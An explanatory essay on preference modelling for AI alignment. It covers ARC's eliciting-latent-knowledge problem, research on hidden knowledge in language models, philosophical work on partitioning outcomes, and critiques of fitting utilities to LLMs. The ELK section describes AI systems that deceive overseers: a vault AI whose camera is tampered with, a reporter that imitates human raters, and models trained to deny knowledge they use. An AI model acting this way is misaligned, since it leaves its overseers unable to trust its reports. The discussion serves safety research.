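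The report's main example is the SmartVault, an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch some of these predicted videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The designers train another model to imitate those judgements, and the SmartVault searches for actions that lead to videos this model would rate as safe.

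Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer.

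If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, two different reporters would also get them all right. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and reports what is there. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but a tampered camera still shows it in place, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

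If people get 20 of the 1,000 answers wrong, the simulator can reproduce their mistakes and match all 1,000 labels, while the translator matches only 980. Training would favour the simulator. More questions of the same kind or raters who were a little harder to fool wouldn't help, since the simulator could learn to imitate those raters too.

According to ARC, the core difficulty is learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's. This is close to Wentworth's pointers problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* argues that a direct translation between the two models probably exists, because both reflect the same reality, but that nobody knows how to find it. A search for any mapping that gives the right answers may instead find the simulator, which translates only the observations and then fills in the rest as a person would.

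ARC offered prizes for proposed solutions and published counterexamples to many of them. Some proposals tried to recognise a human simulator by how useful it was for other tasks, such as predicting people. ARC's *ELK prize results* replies that someone could scramble a simulator's workings so that it was useful only for answering the training questions. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler and faster than an honest translator, so training might select it.

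### Eliciting latent knowledge in 2026

Researchers have since found considerable evidence that language models contain information missing from their answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises work showing that models can often estimate whether their answers are right, and that simple measurements of a model's internal activity can distinguish true statements from false ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes tests in which such measurements on "quirky" models recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The paper's own method trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows.

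In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model replied as if it knew that the user was a woman, but denied this when asked. Many of the methods they tried helped an investigator guess the secret better than simple baselines did. In the most effective method, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model finish it, which requires no access to the model's internal activity. *MechELK* (2026), which does examine internal activity, claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

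In tests like these, the researchers know the right answer or planted the secret themselves, so they can tell when a method has worked. The SmartVault's owners can't check the reporter this way when they need it most, which is when they don't know where the diamond is. Methods that work on planted secrets may also fail in other cases. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

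The problem therefore remains open, and researchers are still working out how to state it. Friedl and colleagues (2026) define it precisely using causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is. The model trains with evaluators of varying quality, and users then ask it to behave as it would for an ideal one. This could work if the model has learned that better evaluators reward answers closer to the truth. But training includes no ideal evaluator, so the model might instead learn to satisfy an imagined evaluator who is only somewhat harder to fool than the best one in training.

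## How outcomes are divided up, in people and in preference models

A rater who could see everything a system did must still decide which differences matter. A preference model learns only about the differences that its list of outcomes records, and people also plan with short lists of outcomes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that how a person divides up the possibilities can be part of what that person values.

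### Meat or dairy?

Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha now thinks and feels that it doesn't matter whether she mixes meat with dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still thinks of each day as starting at sunset.

Aronowitz analyses the case with reinforcement learning, because it separates rewards from the partition an agent plans with. A reward is only a number that arrives at a certain time. To learn from it, the agent has to sort situations and actions into kinds, and keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. In a standard method, each experience changes the estimate as follows:

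Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, γ discounts future rewards and α sets how fast the estimates change. If lunch has no later consequences, each estimate settles near the average reward for its category. Suppose Masha picks a category and then cooks either dish in it, depending on what is in the cupboard.

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
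|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | lamb curry, 10 | roast chicken, 2 | 6 |
| Dairy | paneer curry, 7 | macaroni cheese, 7 | 7 |
| Average | 8.5 | 4.5 | |

If she asks "Meat or dairy?", she learns to choose dairy and averages 7. If she asks "Spicy or mild?", she learns to choose spicy food and averages 8.5. She enjoys each dish just as much either way, but the question changes what she eats.

### When goals determine the partition

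In an idealised case, we could work out the best partition from the rewards. Aronowitz uses a measure from cognitive science, which scores a partition c by the reward from the best plan that uses it, U(π_c), minus the cost of thinking with it, C(c):

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Suppose each category Masha considers lowers the score by 1. Dividing the dishes into spicy and mild then scores 8.5 − 2 = 6.5, dividing them into meat and dairy scores 5, and considering all four dishes separately scores 10 − 4 = 6. A designer would give her the spicy/mild partition. Anyone who saw her using it could guess something about her tastes, but the partition would only reflect those tastes.

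Aronowitz describes hedge-maze robots in the same way. A robot that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that only has to find its way out needs just a floor plan. You could tell each robot's job from its partition, but its designers chose the job first.

She argues that people's partitions have other sources. Psychologists have asked people to watch videos and press a key whenever a new event begins. The viewers largely agree, partly because they use physical boundaries such as the move from indoors to outdoors. Language also seems to matter. In a 2018 study, Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim found that French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction. French tends to use a new verb at that point, and German often doesn't.

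A person's current partition of outcomes may also reflect values she used to hold. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests this, but she points out that memories often update slowly. Rebuilding a partition after every change of mind would take effort, which would be wasted if the person changed her mind back.

### A value or a habit?

Aronowitz concludes that valuing consists partly of how a person divides up the options. She imagines Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing, although he knows a visible coating protects birds much better. On the view that values lie only in rewards, Hamza cares about birds but plans badly. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he kept dividing up options this way. He could resolve the conflict by changing how he divides them up or by caring less about birds.

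Her evidence shows that partitions affect choices and don't always follow from current rewards. That isn't enough to make them values, since nobody would infer from the video study that French speakers care more about changes of direction. A partition also doesn't determine which side a person prefers, since a butcher and a vegan may both ask whether a dish contains meat but hope for different answers.

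Masha's question is a better case for Aronowitz, because none of its answers fits a cheeseburger. Her planning therefore excludes the same meals that the religious rule did. A friend could test whether this is more than habit by offering her a cheeseburger. If she eats it happily and feels no loss when someone suggests choosing by spiciness instead, it seems to be only habit. If she hesitates, or would pay a little more for a meal that keeps meat and dairy apart, she probably still values the separation. But then her feelings and choices show this, and we don't need the partition to explain it.

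Masha never chooses a cheeseburger for lunch because she doesn't consider it. Someone who models her preferences from her lunches might wrongly infer that she dislikes cheeseburgers.

### How finely to divide outcomes

Aronowitz's argument concerns agents with limited time and memory. An ideal agent that followed Jeffrey's theory would give an option the same value however it divided the possibilities. Someone modelling real people has to choose a division, and a fine enough division can make any choices look consistent.

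John Broome discusses this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the climb would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, so they seem to violate transitivity.

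Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home. His ranking, from best to worst, is

home after turning down Rome, Rome, the Alps, home after turning down the Alps.

This is transitive, but you can make any circle of preferences transitive in the same way, by counting an option as a different outcome each time it is compared with a different alternative. With 500 options, there are 124,750 possible pairs, so splitting every option this way produces 249,500 outcomes, two for each pair. Each outcome appears in only one comparison, so no choice can conflict with another or help predict it.

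Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might be such a difference, but the colour of the travel brochure would not. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but the theory now depends on a judgement about what is reasonable to care about, and many followers of Hume wanted decision theory to do without such judgements. Maurice's choices can't settle whether the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes either, because he never gets to choose between them.

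Someone who only wants to predict choices can use a more practical limit, which is to fix the partition before looking at the choices and then test the model on new ones. This guards against utility functions like the one in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) that gives 1 to a shopper's exact purchases and 0 to everything else. That function fits those purchases perfectly but can't predict next week's.

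### Predicting values that nobody has shown

People also care about many outcomes that they have never chosen between. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the problem of predicting these preferences the value generalization problem. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in his bedroom. A music service can predict tastes from the choices of similar listeners, but that method needs precedents, and some important outcomes, such as new kinds of catastrophe, have none.

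De Font-Reaulx argues that we can predict such values because most of them derive from others. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and believes that scorpions sting. To calculate derived values, de Font-Reaulx proposes a network of outcomes linked by the causal relations the person believes in. The value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

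V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

For a simple outcome x that either happens or doesn't, his definition of impact can be rearranged as

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is 50 worse than not having it, and the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is (−50) × (−0.06) = 3. If the injection itself is worth −1, being vaccinated is worth 2. If she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth −1.

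The probabilities have to describe what vaccination causes. Nurses may be more likely than other people to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so flu could be common among vaccinated people even if the vaccine works. De Font-Reaulx therefore wants to calculate what would happen if someone intervened to make o true. The sum must also count each consequence only once. If the 50 already includes missing a week of work, the modeller can't add that week as another term.

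The network allows inferences that a list of utilities doesn't. A system that sees Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. If it knows she did it to avoid flu, it can predict that she would also accept an equally effective tablet.

But someone still has to choose the network's variables. Suppose that vaccinated people who catch flu have a milder illness, worth −20 instead of −50. The benefit of the vaccine is then 0.10 × 50 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.2. A network with only "flu" and "no flu" would miss the benefit of the milder illness. The method also requires knowing what the person believes and which of her values are basic. It works well for scorpions because almost everyone wants to avoid being stung. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke because he thinks it is harmless.

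### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of AI systems. In the best-known example, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The prompt called the two options "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

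They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. A model choosing at random would form a circle like Maurice's in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The paper concludes that language models develop value systems as they get larger.

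The most widely discussed results from Mazeika and colleagues' paper are exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives. By comparing the curves, they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The list of outcomes mixes states of the environment, such as a fall in global poverty, with actions, such as spending an hour writing an essay. It also includes receiving a kayak. We can't infer from a consistent ranking how a language model interprets "you receive a kayak".

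### Whether the utilities survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changing how they presented the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. Each model's utilities correlated strongly across these changes.

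A reader reran the lives experiment with the paper's code, but changed each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life.

Both results can be right, because a small change in utility can produce a large change in an exchange rate. If two countries' curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b divided by a. If a is 0.25, a gap of 0.45 gives a rate of e^1.8, or about 6, while a gap of 0.125 gives e^0.5, or about 1.6. Utilities run from about −3 to 3, so this change in the gap would hardly affect a correlation over hundreds of outcomes.

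The reader also suggested that the model might be treating the options as news. If you hear that an American has been cured of malaria, the cure is good news, but you also learn that an American had malaria, which is unusual and might mean an outbreak. Someone could be less pleased by this than by news of a cure in Nigeria and still value both lives equally. The paper's first author replied that the team had intended the options as news, but still thought it fair to say that the model valued some lives more. The author agreed, however, that the models have no single utility function. When the team let the models reason before answering, the exchange rates moved much closer to 1.

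Adding a neutral answer has an even larger effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model favoured some countries, but on a five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison. This suggests that the forced choices show, at most, how the model breaks ties. It doesn't prove that the model treats lives equally, because a model trained to give acceptable answers might choose the midpoint simply because it is acceptable. A choice that depends on the order of the options is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues treat "always pick A" as an expression of indifference, while *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats it as a response to superficial features of the question. On either reading, the model has shown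 no preference between the two outcomes.

More recent tests also find that rankings are more stable than amounts. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports an experiment that gave eight models 18 dilemmas in two languages. The models' choice probabilities moved by about 0.2 on average, and between two and six majority choices reversed, but when two of the models were compared, the same one was more decisive in both languages. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that prompts with decisive or judgmental wording bring out stronger preferences than prompts about aesthetics or psychology.

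The utilities may not influence anything besides answers to such questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes experiments in which models were offered outcomes with high fitted utility in return for good work. The offers did not reliably improve the work, although other cues, such as urging the model to try hard, did affect quality, so the models were capable of doing better. They may not have believed the offers, but the result is still a reason not to treat a fitted utility as a goal the model will pursue.

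### Preferences as the result of reasoning

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong starting point even for people. If we know only that someone prefers one option to another, we know very little, because the preference doesn't include her reasons. People construct preferences from values such as health, honesty and beauty, and a model that leaves out these values will have trouble predicting what people would want in a new situation.

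People's values also don't always combine into a single ranking. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, a person can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year in the second country would make her choose it. If it doesn't, no pair of ordinary utilities can represent her attitude, because equal utilities would mean she was indifferent and unequal ones would mean she already had a preference.

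Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such decisions in three stages. The person first evaluates each option separately by each of her values, such as freedom and security. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides what to do.

A defender of utility functions can accept much of this. A function that takes freedom and security as inputs can summarise the result of weighing the two, so it doesn't imply that preferences are basic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of comparisons between whole histories would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. De Font-Reaulx's network keeps the numbers and adds some of the reasons. It doesn't solve the emigrant's problem, because it gives each outcome a single value. A modeller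 could use ranges instead. If staying is worth somewhere between 3 and 7 and moving between 4 and 6, a small bonus for moving need not make it the better option.

Evidence that people construct their answers on the spot would support the critics, but some of it is weak. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that ratings on a 100-point scale differed by an average of 17.7 points between two wordings of the same request. The survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, and the difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

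### What a modeller has to decide and report

Suppose a hospital builds a preference model to help choose your friend's treatment. Its designers first have to decide which variables to include. They might include only her health, or also where she will live and whether she agreed to the treatment. If they leave out her agreement, the model will treat a cure she agreed to and a cure forced on her as the same outcome.

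The designers also have to choose how finely to divide each variable. "Well" might again group a full recovery with one that leaves her deaf. They can check a category by splitting it and asking people whether they care which part they get. They should make the split before fitting the model, because splitting outcomes afterwards can hide any inconsistency.

A report on the model should quote the descriptions raters saw and list the answers they could choose. One version of the questionnaires in *Mind the Gap* (2026), for example, offers both "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide". This distinguishes indifference from being unable to compare the outcomes, which a forced choice cannot do. The report should also state what raters could see of the outcomes and whether the results held under other wordings.

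Readers also need to know who chose the variables and how finely to divide them. Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace one language model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Another language model played the citizens, six for each question. The researchers used census data to describe each citizen by age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state, then assigned a political party at random. They did not include religion, so a citizen's faith could affect the vote only if the model guessed it from the rest of the description.
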